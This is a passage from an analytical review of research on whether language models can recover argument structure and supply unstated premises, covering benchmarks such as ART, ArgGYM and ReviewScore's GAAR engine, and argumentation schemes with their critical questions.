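The published average for linked questions, 49.5, cannot be derived from the detailed scores. GPT-4o scored at least 53.0 on each of the three collections with published linked scores, so no weighting of them gives an average that low. The short texts also supply 17 linked questions, but the paper gives no scores for them. Convergent questions have a higher published average than linked questions but a lower recomputed one. Divergent questions have the lowest average on every calculation.

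### Scores near zero

Several open models scored close to zero on some tasks. Guessing would get about a fifth of the one-answer questions right, so a poor understanding of arguments doesn't by itself explain these scores. For example, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.4 on finding the conclusion of a single step in the short texts, where guessing would get about 58 of the 290 questions right.

The model may have answered in a format the scoring program could not read, or the answer key may not have matched the questions. Some of the scores suggest a simpler mistake. The consumer comments yielded only 11 questions about finding a second conclusion that a premise supports. One right answer out of 11 would score 9.1 per cent, or at least 3.3 as a macro-F1 over five options. The published score for Qwen 2.5 72B is 1.4, which is above zero but too low for even one right answer.

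Most of the open models' scores on these divergent tasks are multiples of 0.2, which is what dividing the number of right answers by 500 would give as a percentage. If the divisor was 500 even for tasks with fewer questions, a score of 1.4 means seven right answers out of 11, or 64 per cent. This is a guess from the arithmetic, but it also fits the other small sets of divergent questions. GPT-4o's scores don't follow the pattern, so its lead over the open models may be smaller than it looks.

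Other scores of zero are harder to explain this way. One task gives the model a chain of reasoning and asks it to find another two-step route to the same conclusion. The student essays supply 3,279 such questions, and guessing would get about 131 right. Yet all five of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models tested on them scored zero. Unreadable answers seem the most likely cause, since the prompts for two-answer tasks require a list of numbers.

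### Why the longest texts were the easiest

GPT-4o did best on the computer graphics papers, even though the papers are long and technical. It scored 90.5 on serial questions and 86.4 on convergent ones, while its best scores on any other collection were 65.1 and 46.7. Gemechu and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which they drew at random from the same text. A graphics paper contains 324 annotated statements on average, compared with averages of 5 to 26 for the other collections, so most of its wrong options are about a different topic and a model can rule them out without tracing any inference.

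In a short text, every option is about the same point. If a text has only five statements and the question already uses two, the remaining three can't fill a list of five. GPT-4o scored 3.5 on finding another convergent premise in the short texts, far below chance, which again suggests a fault in the questions.

The sample questions have other flaws. One, about a breast cancer trial, offers the same wrong answer twice. Its passage places each statement immediately before the one it supports, so a model could find the answer by reading the next sentence. In another question, the model must identify the premise behind two conclusions about success and risk. The options include both "great success requires taking great risks" and a statement that more risks bring greater success, and a reader could defend either. The researchers excluded alternative answers from the wrong options when annotators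 had marked them, but could not exclude unmarked ones.

Three of ART's collections, including the student essays, have thousands of convergent questions and no linked ones. If their annotators did not distinguish linked premises from convergent ones, some premises that ART presents as independent probably depend on each other.

### Do the results show a lack of understanding?

GPT-4o averaged about 74 across the seven collections on finding the conclusion of a single step, against a chance level of 20. That is hard to square with the claim that models cannot understand argument structure at all. The claim has better support from longer chains. When a question supplied a premise and an intermediate conclusion and required the final conclusion, GPT-4o's average fell to about 53. It only had to find what the intermediate conclusion supported, which is the same job as before with one more statement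 to read. On the student essays, the score dropped from 68.9 to 25.5. (The questions come from different parts of the texts, so the extra statement may not be the whole cause.)

In another test, GPT-4o had to write the missing statements itself instead of choosing from options. Two experienced annotators judged 95 answers and accepted suitable ones even if they differed from the original. The F1 was 25.8. In most failures, GPT-4o copied statements from elsewhere in the argument or strung them together, which would leave a critic with a premise in the wrong place. This is perhaps the strongest evidence for the paper's view, though it covers one model and few questions, and the annotators' agreement was moderate (kappa 0.44).

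It is also unclear how well people would do. Gemechu and colleagues treat the original annotators' kappa of 0.6 as an upper bound, but those annotators built structures from scratch, and kappa and F1 are different measures. No people took the multiple-choice test for comparison.

The results suggest that GPT-4o could often follow one step but was much less reliable over several. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the newer or larger ones did better. o1-preview beat GPT-4o by almost ten points on two convergent premises, and the largest Llama scored nearly twice as high as the 70B version. Ajjour and colleagues likewise found that scores on argument reasoning rose with model size. There seem to be no ART scores for the leading models of 2026, so evidence about them has to come from other tests.

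### Reasoning chains in scientific papers

In *ARCHE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on the introductions of 70 *Nature Communications* papers. A model receives an introduction and points from the abstracts of the papers it cites, then builds a reasoning tree leading to the paper's central idea. The model may add unstated premises or intermediate steps. Each step must be a deduction (applying a rule to a case), an induction (generalising from cases) or an abduction (explaining an observation), and its premises must have the matching labels.

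The share of valid steps ranged from 15.8 per cent for GPT-4o to 41.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro in its thinking mode. Introductions averaged 31 sentences, and no model averaged more than 5.8 valid steps per introduction. Producing more steps didn't help much, as Grok 4 averaged 20.1 steps, of which 4.9 were valid.

These figures look worse than ART's, but much of the difficulty lay in the labelling, which an ordinary critic doesn't need. A step that paired a premise labelled for deduction with one labelled for abduction counted as wrong, whatever its content. When Li, Liu and colleagues considered only well-formed steps, GPT-4o's accuracy was 57 to 63 per cent, depending on the type of reasoning, and Grok 3's was 74 to 87 per cent.

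The scoring also mostly fails to test whether a reconstruction is faithful to the paper. Three models voted on whether each conclusion followed from its premises, and their joint verdict matched human judgments more than 88 per cent of the time. But this method would count a sound inference as correct even if it isn't in the paper, and would count an accurate account of a weak inference as an error. The second problem matters more for oversight, because a critic's job is to find the weak steps that are actually in the argument.

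### Newer models

Models from late 2025 are very good at identifying which reasoning steps depend on which when they are given the steps. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used 2,417 questions that require several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a particular film was born. Given the smaller questions that make up each one, along with their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the dependencies with an F1 of 0.994, and GPT-5 scored 0.986.

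Building the whole structure from the original question and a set of paragraphs was harder. Claude recovered 92 per cent of the dependencies in two-step problems and 81 per cent in four-step ones, while Llama 3.1 70B recovered 78 and 34 per cent. Llama did especially badly where two lines of reasoning join. It recovered 70 per cent of the dependencies in problems with no such join and 35 per cent in problems with one. Even when given the steps, it often skipped an intermediate one and drew an arrow straight to the final question. In the bus argument, that would mean linking the holiday directly to the taxi, and a critic who read it that way might not think to check whether the bus runs.

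Llama 3.1 70B, which also took ART, scored 0.899 here on drawing arrows between supplied steps, but no higher than 45.5 out of 100 on serial questions in any ART collection. Some of that gap may come from ART's faults. Still, it is obvious that finding a director's birthplace requires knowing who the director is, while essays rarely state what each reason supports. Claude's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do on essays.

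GPT-5 has also turned fact-checkers' written explanations into graphs, and *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) describes its agreement with human annotators as strong. Every graph runs from the claim through the cited study to the fallacy, so GPT-5 did not have to work out the overall structure.

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) comes closest to testing whether a model can work out which claims fail when a premise fails. Most of its problems consist of symbolic premises and rules, and a program computes the right answers. In one task, the model must recover the complete chain of support for a claim. In another, it is given a change to the argument and must name every claim whose status changes and its new status. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at its high reasoning setting, solved 49.2 per cent of the chain problems and 22.5 per cent of the change problems. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 85.8 and 86.7 per cent,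 respectively.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low on changes, but it earned 88.8 out of 100 when partly correct answers received credit, so it usually traced most of the consequences correctly but got something wrong. A critic who makes one such mistake may attack a conclusion that still holds. The newer model's improvement is large and directly relevant, although other recent models lagged. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, solved 46.7 per cent of the change problems. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models.

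Together with Liu and colleagues' results, this suggests that ART's broad conclusion is out of date for the best models, at least when the structure is explicit. It is much less certain whether they recover that structure equally well from untidy prose. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 99.2 per cent of the one ArgGYM task that starts from a description in words, but the descriptions use controlled language that spells out the rules.

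Ordinary programs can find some faults in a recovered structure without help from a language model. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted errors in 112 annotated graphs of short texts, including circles in which a statement supports itself. Gemini 3.7 Flash caught 97 per cent of the circles, but it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as faulty and sometimes gave a different verdict when shown the same graph again. An ordinary program caught every planted error in about a millisecond per graph, with no false alarms. The program could not check whether an arrow matched what the writer meant, so a reader still has to judge that.

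## Supplying unstated premises

Most of the tests described so far use explicit statements. But a critic may need to attack an unstated premise, such as that the 7:40 bus does not run on public holidays. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise or conclusion an enthymeme. Completing one is harder than linking sentences, because the text doesn't contain the answer.

### The formal task and its trivial solution

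Let P be the stated premises joined by "and", and let C be the conclusion. If P does not entail C, the task is to find a premise Q such that

P, Q ⊢ C,

where ⊢ stands for "entails". In other words, the completed argument must be valid. That is easy to achieve with the all-purpose premise "if P, then C", which logicians call the associated conditional. In the bus example, it reads, "If tomorrow is a public holiday, we should not count on the 7:40 bus tomorrow." This completes the argument without explaining what the holiday has to do with the bus. C itself would also work as Q, although the argument would then assume what it is meant to prove.

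A standard result in logic shows how the other candidates relate to the associated conditional:

P, Q ⊢ C exactly when Q ⊢ (P → C).

A premise completes the argument only if it entails the associated conditional, so that conditional is the weakest premise that will do. Any stronger premise may attribute more to the author than they would claim. Entailment gives no reason to prefer a premise about the timetable to one about crowded buses. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) accept this limit in their formal definition in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. For them, entailment shows that a reconstruction is complete, but a complete reconstruction may still misread the text.

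### Commitments, plausibility and charity

Trudy Govier's *The Problem of Missing Premises* illustrates the difficulty with an argument by the ecologist Garrett Hardin. Hardin suggested limiting population by sterilizing women after their nth child. He expected nobody to be shocked if n were 20, and proposed lowering n until it controlled the population. The associated conditional says that if sterilization is permissible after the twentieth child, it is permissible at whatever point population control requires. This is no easier to assess than Hardin's original inference. A more general premise would be that whatever is permissible in an extreme case is also permissible in a less extreme but socially important one. A critic can easily find counterexamples to this premise, but Hardin never stated it, and it is easier to attack than what he did say.

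Govier would first look for premises that fit the arguer's known beliefs and commitments, and only then apply charity, the principle of reading an argument in a reasonable form. She warns against too much charity because people sometimes reason in ways that others find odd or wrong. The right premise also depends on why someone is reconstructing the argument. A judge who wants to know whether the conclusion is true has reason to consider the strongest version, while a critic who accuses an opponent of a mistake needs the version the opponent is committed to.

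Unstated conclusions are usually easier to supply than unstated premises. Govier's example is an advertisement claiming that bigger burgers are better and that Burger King's are bigger. Anyone who accepts both claims is committed to the conclusion that Burger King's burgers are better. But people are not committed to every claim that would entail something they believe, so attributing a missing premise to them requires further evidence.

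Pastor and Oostdijk narrow the choice of missing premises by requiring the completed argument to follow a recognized pattern of everyday reasoning. One tweet in their dataset cites a statement by Deborah Birx, a US health official, to support the claim that a vaccine was not proven to prevent infection. The pattern, argument from position to know, requires the premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines. Unlike the associated conditional, this premise gives a critic something to investigate. Even with such guidance, the five annotators agreed only moderately on which tweets contained an enthymeme.

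### Arguments that are not meant to be deductive

Requiring the unstated premise Q to make an argument valid treats every argument as an incomplete deduction. Walton and Macagno (2009) question this in *Enthymemes, Argumentation Schemes and Topics*, using an example from a logic textbook: "The corporate tax should be abolished; it encourages waste and high prices." The textbook gives the missing premise as "whatever encourages waste and high prices should be abolished." A single useful institution that encourages both would refute that premise, although the speaker might readily admit the exception.

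In the alternative account, which Walton and Macagno trace to Aristotle, the speaker relies on something that holds for the most part. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn it. A cloudy sky is a reason to expect rain, and a high barometer reading is a reason not to. Someone can accept both reasons on the same morning and weigh them, but if both were strict rules, they would imply that it will rain and that it won't.

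The argument for the deductive approach is that it moves all the uncertainty into the premises, which a critic can examine one by one. Govier replies that every reconstructed argument would then be valid, so no fallacies of reasoning would remain. She also argues that a false premise added by an analyst doesn't count against the original argument unless its author relied on it. She seems right about what people mean, but the deductive form may still be useful if everyone keeps track of who added each premise.

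Requiring validity affects how an unstated premise is worded. "Most things that encourage waste should be abolished" does not entail that the corporate tax should be abolished, even if the tax encourages waste. A standard logic program will accept an argument that uses "whatever encourages waste" or the corresponding conditional, but will reject one that uses the cautious version the speaker probably had in mind.

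### Early tests of choosing a premise

The first widely used test avoided the problem of open-ended answers by offering two options. For *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) collected about 2,000 arguments from news comments. The model received each argument's claim and reason, then chose between two possible warrants (unstated premises linking the reason to the claim). The warrants were similarly worded and both plausible, but one supported the claim and the other led to the opposite claim.

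The 2018 language model BERT did surprisingly well at choosing which of two warrants connects a reason to a claim. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) found that cue words in the warrants, especially "not", could account for all of its success. When they rebalanced the data so that the cues appeared equally often in right and wrong answers, BERT scored at most 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

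### How AAR works

Newer systems write the missing premises themselves. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) presents Automatic Argument Reconstruction (AAR), a five-step engine that finds the premises behind criticisms in peer reviews.

1. A language model copies out the reviewer's conclusion and stated reasons.
2. Using these and the paper under review, the model drafts a full list of premises and a conclusion. It also translates them into first-order logic, a notation with symbols for "if", "not", "all" and "some", and writes a proof.
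3. The model writes a short program that sends the formulas to a solver, which is ordinary software that checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If the argument is invalid or circular, the model returns to step 2.
4. The model translates the formulas back into English, which makes it clear exactly what they assert.
5. The model judges whether this English version is faithful to the review. If not, it returns to step 2 with an explanation of what is wrong.

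To test validity, the solver receives the premises and the negation of the conclusion. If they cannot all be true, the premises entail the conclusion. The engine stops after ten rounds and returns its last attempt, even if that attempt failed a test.

Without feedback, 89.5 per cent of Claude Sonnet 3.7's single-draft reconstructions were valid, but human annotators rated their faithfulness only 2.91 out of 5 on average. With feedback, over an average of about three rounds, all the reconstructions were valid and faithfulness rose to 4.47.

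In one published example, the engine's draft was valid but unfaithful. A reviewer had remarked that the authors could have tried one prompt instead of several, and that the trade-off between performance and cost would be interesting to see. The draft's conclusion was that the authors *should* have tried this. To make the argument valid, the engine added the premise that authors should do anything they could have done that would be interesting to see. With feedback, it produced the milder conclusion that the alternative would have been interesting to evaluate.

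Another example suggests that the feedback can miss distortions. A reviewer complained that a paper left two questions unanswered: whether a model could break down unfamiliar problems, and what made it combine the partial answers correctly. The final reconstruction includes a premise that the paper fails to answer the first question, but no such premise for the second. The second question appears only in a rule that failing to answer *either* question is enough. Ryu and colleagues (2025) class this reconstruction as faithful, but it implies that answering the first question would seem to answer the whole complaint.

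### What GAAR adds

AAR assumes that the argument it is reconstructing is a sound deduction. Several of the same researchers therefore developed GAAR, a generalized version with four changes, for the 2026 paper by Ryu and colleagues.

The prompt now describes several types of argument and how to reconstruct them. One version covers deduction, induction, analogy and inference to an explanation, while another uses 60 of Walton's patterns. A separate step checks for fallacies before the model drafts anything. If it finds a formal fallacy (an error in the argument's logical form), the engine skips the validity test so that it does not repair the error.

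The third change splits the faithfulness test into accuracy, completeness and parsimony. An accurate reconstruction does not misstate or overgeneralize the premises, a complete one includes every premise the argument needs, and a parsimonious one includes no others. Finally, the solver removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses. If two sets of premises each prove the conclusion, it keeps both.

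Ryu and colleagues illustrate the engine with a short argument that society should allow abortion because it allows contraception, and both prevent the development of a potential human being. The argument adds that the analogy is even closer for the morning-after pill. The engine first flags a false equivalence, which is an informal fallacy, so the validity test still applies. The first draft contains these two unstated premises:

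∀x (P(x) → M(x))

∀x ∀y ((M(x) ∧ M(y) ∧ L(x)) → L(y))

Here P(x) means that x prevents the development of a potential human being, M(x) that x has the morally relevant property, and L(x) that we allow (or should allow) x. The first formula means that everything with P has M. The second means that if two things have M and we allow one, we should allow the other. The solver accepts the argument and removes the premise about the morning-after pill, which the proof does not use.

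The model then rejects the draft as inaccurate because these premises also cover abstinence and celibacy, which the author did not have in mind. The second draft mentions only contraception and abortion. It includes the premises that if both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar, and that if they are relevantly similar and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. This draft passes all the tests.

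The revision avoids attributing a sweeping principle to the author. But together, the new premises do little more than state the associated conditional in two steps, and a critic can no longer test them on other cases. The final version also omits the morning-after pill, which the author used to strengthen the analogy. The model nevertheless labeled the reconstruction complete.

### Validity and faithfulness scores

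Ryu and colleagues compared the engines with models that received a single prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the more faithful of two reconstructions, one of which came from the version of GAAR with four argument types. A method as faithful as GAAR would win about half the comparisons, excluding ties.

| Method | Valid (%) | Faithfulness wins against GAAR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 40.8 | 26.4 |
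| GPT-5.2 without reasoning, prompted | 51.7 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, prompted | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking, prompted | 59.2 | 44.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking, prompted | 60.8 | 48.0 |
| AAR | 100 | 21.4 |
| GAAR with four argument types | 100 | – |
| GAAR with 60 argument types | 100 | 46.5 |

Both engines ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking turned off. AAR did badly largely because it recast ordinary arguments as strict deductions, a mistake that mattered less in scientific reviews. AAR's poor result is the clearest evidence here that perfect validity is a poor indicator of faithfulness.

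GAAR's advantage in faithfulness over the best prompted models is much less certain. The validity percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 120, so the test probably used 120 arguments. With that many comparisons, two equally faithful methods could easily produce a win rate from 41 to 59 per cent. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all fall within this range, while those for AAR and gpt-oss-120b do not. The safest conclusion is that GAAR makes reconstructions valid without an obvious loss of faithfulness.

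The validity scores also measure different things. A prompted model had one attempt, whereas an engine could try again until the solver accepted its answer. The engine's prompt instructs the model to add any formal premise the proof still needs, but the researchers forbade such additions when testing the prompted models.

More reasoning improved the validity of GPT-5.2's reconstructions far more than their faithfulness. These models date from the second half of 2025, and stronger ones may need less help from a solver. It is less clear that they will be better at working out what an author meant.

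Ryu and colleagues also removed parts of GAAR to see which ones mattered. Without faithfulness feedback, the engine won 25.3 per cent of comparisons against the full version. With a single general test of faithfulness in place of the three specific ones, it won 38.2 per cent. Removing one of the three specific tests made too little difference to measure with a sample of this size. The steps for handling fallacies mattered most on arguments with formal fallacies, where the engine with those steps won 73.6 per cent of comparisons against one without them.

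The instructions about charity were inconsistent. Within GAAR, the model is told to prefer the strongest sensible reading of an ambiguous passage, but when it compares finished reconstructions, it is told not to reward a more charitable version. A reconstruction could therefore follow GAAR's instructions by being charitable and then lose the comparison for the same reason.

### How a valid reconstruction can distort an argument

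One published reconstruction shows a less obvious problem. The original text gives four numbered reasons against compulsory vaccination: it violates bodily autonomy, damages trust, ignores differences in individual risk, and is unnecessary because less intrusive measures would work. The text also appeals to a well-known doctor's opinion. The reconstruction connects the four reasons to the conclusion with one premise: if all four are true, governments should reject compulsory vaccination.

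The connecting premise turns convergent reasons into linked ones. If a critic refuted the point about trust, the premise would no longer apply, and the conclusion would rest entirely on the doctor's opinion. In the original argument, three other reasons would remain.

The deductive approach encourages this mistake. With two reasons, the associated conditional is

(p₁ ∧ p₂) → C,

which requires both. To keep the reasons independent, a reconstruction would need p₁ → C and p₂ → C, but these say that each reason is enough alone. Many authors would reject that too, since they think that their reasons add up. Classical logic has no simple way to express several reasons that jointly make a strong case but can survive the loss of one.

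The solver also cannot distinguish a good proof from one that depends on a contradiction. GAAR's published code counts an argument as valid if its premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true together. Contradictory premises pass this test whatever the conclusion is. If a reconstruction included strict rules that a cloudy sky means rain and a high barometer reading means dry weather, observing both would create a contradiction, and the solver would accept the argument as proof of either outcome. The faithfulness test might catch the problem.

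A faithful reconstruction is sometimes invalid. In another example, the premises are that cultures would disagree widely about moral issues if there were no objective moral absolutes, and that they do disagree widely. The conclusion is that there are no such absolutes. This is a fallacy, because cultures might disagree even if moral absolutes existed. GAAR preserves the invalid form. An engine that required validity could add the premise that cultures would disagree *only* if there were no absolutes, but a critic would then be arguing with a claim the author never made.

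### The Arguinas dataset

Ryu and colleagues used GAAR to create Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 arguments and their reconstructions. The arguments come from debating handbooks, a debate website, *New York Times* opinion pieces, a collection of persuasive texts by people and Claude, and two sets generated by GPT-5 models. People wrote roughly 43 per cent of the arguments. The team ran GAAR with Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 at its highest setting produced better reconstructions but cost more than four times as much.

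The reconstructions contain eight premises on average, and an average of 41 per cent are unstated. The share is 52 per cent in the newer debating handbook and 38 per cent in ordinary arguments generated by GPT-5 models, which suggests that more of the reasoning is explicit in the generated arguments.

The 41 per cent measures what GAAR added, and some of that is there only to make the proof work. For example, one argument against banning experiments on animals is that the experiments led to medical breakthroughs that were impossible by other means, and that animals share their basic biology with people. The reconstruction has five premises, two of which are conditionals. One leads from these facts to the claim that the experiments save lives, and the other leads from that claim to the conclusion that society should not ban them. These conditionals make up 40 per cent of the premises, but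 a reader would learn little from them about the author's hidden assumptions.

### Training models on Arguinas

The researchers then tested whether learning to reconstruct arguments helps with seven other tasks. In one experiment, they trained base models on Arguinas and then on each task and compared them with models trained only on that task. In another, they trained models that could already follow instructions on Arguinas alone, then compared them with the originals. The table shows the change in each score, in percentage points.

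| Task | Qwen3-4B, then task | Qwen3-8B, then task | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the better argument | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +11.5 |
| Picking the more convincing argument, with reasons | +0.4 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| Predicting persuasiveness | +2.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
| Judging novelty | +0.5 | +0.3 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
| Choosing the warrant | +4.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +4.3 |
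| Legal reasoning | +11.3 | +8.2 | −3.7 | +1.5 |
| Logical reading comprehension | +4.9 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.7 |

Most of the changes are positive, but many are small. The large gains in legal reasoning come from a test with only 98 questions. Little of the gain is specific to Arguinas, since training Qwen3-8B on an older, synthetic reconstruction dataset raised its score from 54.7 to 61.6, while training it on Arguinas raised it to 62.9. Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score on the same test fell from 65.4 to 61.7 after training on Arguinas.

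Arguinas was the second-best form of preliminary training for picking the better argument with both base models. With Qwen3-4B, training on just the text of the arguments, without the reconstructions, worked slightly better.

The warrant task in the table is the one from 2018. Qwen3-8B reached 92.6 per cent on it after both stages of training, but the benchmark's known word cues make that figure hard to interpret. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was not trained on the task, scored 71.7 per cent before Arguinas training and 73.8 after it. That gain of about two points is better evidence that learning to reconstruct arguments helps, because the model could not have learned the cues from the task's training examples.

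The researchers excluded fallacious arguments from the training data after finding that including them lowered test scores. They attribute the drop to the tests, whose arguments are mostly free of fallacies. But an overseer would especially want help with faulty arguments, and these results provide little evidence about whether the training gives that help.

After training on Arguinas, Qwen3-8B produced valid reconstructions 95 per cent of the time, compared with 25.8 per cent for the ordinary Qwen3-8B without thinking. But the ordinary model won 64 per cent of the faithfulness comparisons between them. The training seems to have taught the model the form of a valid argument better than how to report what the author said.

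### Adding premises to argument graphs

*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, August 2026) works with individual links between statements instead of whole arguments. It uses short texts in which people have already marked which statements support or attack each other. DeepSeek v3.2 receives two statements and the label for their relation, then writes premises to connect them. Other software turns all the statements into logical formulas, treats sufficiently similar phrases as equivalent, and uses a solver to check whether the first statement and the added premises entail the second, contradict it or do neither.

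On 420 pairs, divided equally among the three relations, the solver's answer matched the label in 42.6 per cent of cases without added premises and 51.2 per cent with one. Accuracy peaked at 55.5 per cent with a chain of four, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Because DeepSeek had already been given the label, the improvement does not show that the system can discover how two statements are related. Feng and Hunter also chose the similarity settings using the same pairs. Even with these advantages, the formal reasoning failed to recover the relation in almost half the cases, though some of those failures may come from the translation into logic rather than the premises.

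One example also shows that a longer chain of premises may be less faithful to the text. The text argues that landfills are a bad way to handle trash because they produce a lot of odor. As a single added premise, DeepSeek wrote that odor is a negative environmental impact. When asked for a longer chain, it wrote that odor indicates poor decomposition, decomposition releases harmful gases, the gases pollute the air, and polluted air harms people's health. The writer complained about a smell, so a critic who challenged the medical evidence would be answering a different argument.

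An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), used DeepSeek to generate both helpful and unhelpful premises. The unhelpful ones were meant to make the stated premise contradict the claim or have no bearing on it. If a model can supply a premise for whichever relation a prompt requests, the fit of a premise is weak evidence that the argument's author had it in mind.

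## Using argumentation schemes and critical questions

A solver can confirm that premises entail a conclusion, but a critic also needs to know what kind of inference the author intended. People argue from what an expert said, from a cause to its effect, or from a goal to a way of reaching it, and each kind can fail in different ways. Argumentation theorists call these common patterns argumentation schemes. Each scheme comes with critical questions for testing particular uses of it. The standard catalogue is *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), by Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno. One version of GAAR drew on Walton's patterns.

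### Argument from expert opinion

This scheme has two premises and a conclusion:

1. E is an expert in the field that claim A belongs to.
2. E asserts that A is true.
3. So A is true.

Suppose the owner of a brick house built in 1890 asks a chatbot how to repair the mortar. The chatbot recommends cement mortar because "the structural engineer Dana Whitlock calls it the most durable choice". (Whitlock is fictional.) The table applies the scheme's six critical questions to this answer.

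| Critical question | For the chatbot's answer |
|---|---|
| How credible is E as an expert? | Does Whitlock exist, and is she a qualified engineer? |
| Is E an expert in the right field? | Do structural engineers know about mortar in old houses? |
| What did E say that implies A? | What were her words, and was she talking about old brick? |
| Is E trustworthy? | Does a cement company pay her? |
| Do other experts agree? | What do specialists in old buildings recommend? |
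| What evidence does E have? | Has she seen how cement mortar lasts in walls like this one? |

The question about her words matters especially here, because language models sometimes invent quotations or apply real ones to the wrong subject. If Whitlock was talking about modern brick, premise 2 is false. The question about trustworthiness can lead to an undercut instead. If a cement company pays her, she may still be an expert who said exactly this, but her opinion is a weaker reason to believe the claim.

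### Argument from cause to effect

The chatbot could have reached the same recommendation without an expert, using an argument from cause to effect: "Cement is harder than lime mortar, so the joints will last longer." Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, illustrate this scheme with a claim from the 2016 US election debates: generally, if people pour into the country, Americans lose their jobs; people are pouring in; so Americans are losing their jobs. The critical questions are how strong the generalization is and whether other factors could interfere in this case.

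In the house example, a critic would ask whether harder mortar generally lasts longer, and whether something about this wall could change the result, such as soft old bricks that crumble when the mortar traps moisture. Whitlock's qualifications no longer matter, so a critic who mistook this for an argument from expert opinion would ask the wrong questions, even after identifying the conclusion correctly.

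### Presumption and the burden of proof

Walton, Reed and Macagno regard most everyday arguments as presumptive, meaning that they are defeasible and support their conclusions only provisionally. The critical questions suggest where to look for exceptions.

The questions also affect who has to prove what. Once the chatbot has cited an engineer, the owner has some reason to follow the advice. If the owner asks what Whitlock said, the burden of proof shifts back to the chatbot, which has to produce the quotation or give up the argument. But if "Is she biased?" also shifted the burden, anyone could block any expert's testimony just by asking it. On one view that Walton, Reed and Macagno discuss, some questions shift the burden only when the person asking has evidence to back them up.

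### Objections to the catalogue

The catalogue has 60 main schemes in three families: types of reasoning, arguments that rely on a source, and arguments that apply rules to cases. Some schemes overlap. "We should build the bridge because it will cut traffic" could be practical reasoning (reasoning from a goal to a means of achieving it) or an argument from consequences. *Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier project in which six coders, two of them experts, sorted 256 arguments from a Canadian provincial election into 14 schemes. The coders found some arguments hard to classify because key terms in the schemes were too open to interpretation.

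Critics also object that no principle determines what belongs on the list. Walton, Reed and Macagno collected patterns from actual arguments and called their classification provisional. The argumentation theorist Jean Wagemans offers an alternative that starts from general features. In his Periodic Table of Arguments, the type depends on three things:

- whether the premise comments on the conclusion as a whole, as in "Einstein said so"
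- whether the premise and conclusion share a subject or a predicate
- whether each of them states a fact, a value or a policy

This gives 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 types.

Wagemans' periodic table is more systematic than Walton's schemes, but its labels seem less useful to a critic. In a 2016 debate, Hillary Clinton argued that people too dangerous to fly are too dangerous to buy a gun. Under Walton's scheme, this is practical reasoning from analogy, so a critic would compare boarding a plane with buying a gun. In Wagemans' table, it is a value premise supporting a policy conclusion about the same subject, which gives a critic little idea of what might be wrong with the comparison.

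A deeper objection is that common ways of reasoning are not necessarily good ones, and the catalogue includes appeals to fear and to popular opinion. Its defenders can reply that a scheme provides only provisional support and that the critical questions separate good uses from bad. But the questions don't cover every weakness. In the mortar example, someone should ask whether "durable" describes the mortar or the whole wall, since hard mortar might outlast the bricks around it. When Calvo Figueras and Agerri had language models write critical questions, 16 per cent of the valid ones were requests for a definition of this kind, while none of the questions from Walton's templates were.

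The standard list of critical questions is incomplete, so a judge can't conclude that an argument is strong just because it survives them; it may still be weak. The list may still remind the judge of questions they would otherwise have missed.

### How consistently people label schemes

A list of questions is useful only if people can tell which scheme an argument uses. Early annotators often disagreed about this. In one project that Visser and colleagues describe, which used a different classification, annotators with minimal training reached a kappa of 0.1, rising to 0.307 after more training and better guidelines. Lawrence, Visser and colleagues responded to such problems with a decision tree that leads annotators through a series of simple questions to one of Walton's 60 schemes.

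Visser, Lawrence and colleagues used such a tree in *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes* and reached a kappa of 0.723 for Walton's schemes, which is good agreement for a task with 60 possible answers. The kappa appears to have been calculated from only about 50 arguments, because two trained annotators split 505 arguments from a Clinton–Trump debate and both labelled only 10 per cent of them.

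The annotators matched all but 14 of the 505 arguments to one of Walton's schemes, but could fully classify only 83 per cent in Wagemans' system. The ten most common schemes covered about three-quarters of the arguments, so a judge might not need to learn all 60. Which schemes matter most would depend on the setting, however. Argument from expert opinion appeared only three times in the debate but is probably much more common in chatbot answers that cite sources.

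### Recognizing a scheme and judging its use

Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite a 2021 test in which BERT chose the right scheme from seven categories only 27.5 per cent of the time. Newer models seem much better at this. But Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, argue that models often recognize a scheme but can't tell whether someone has used it properly.

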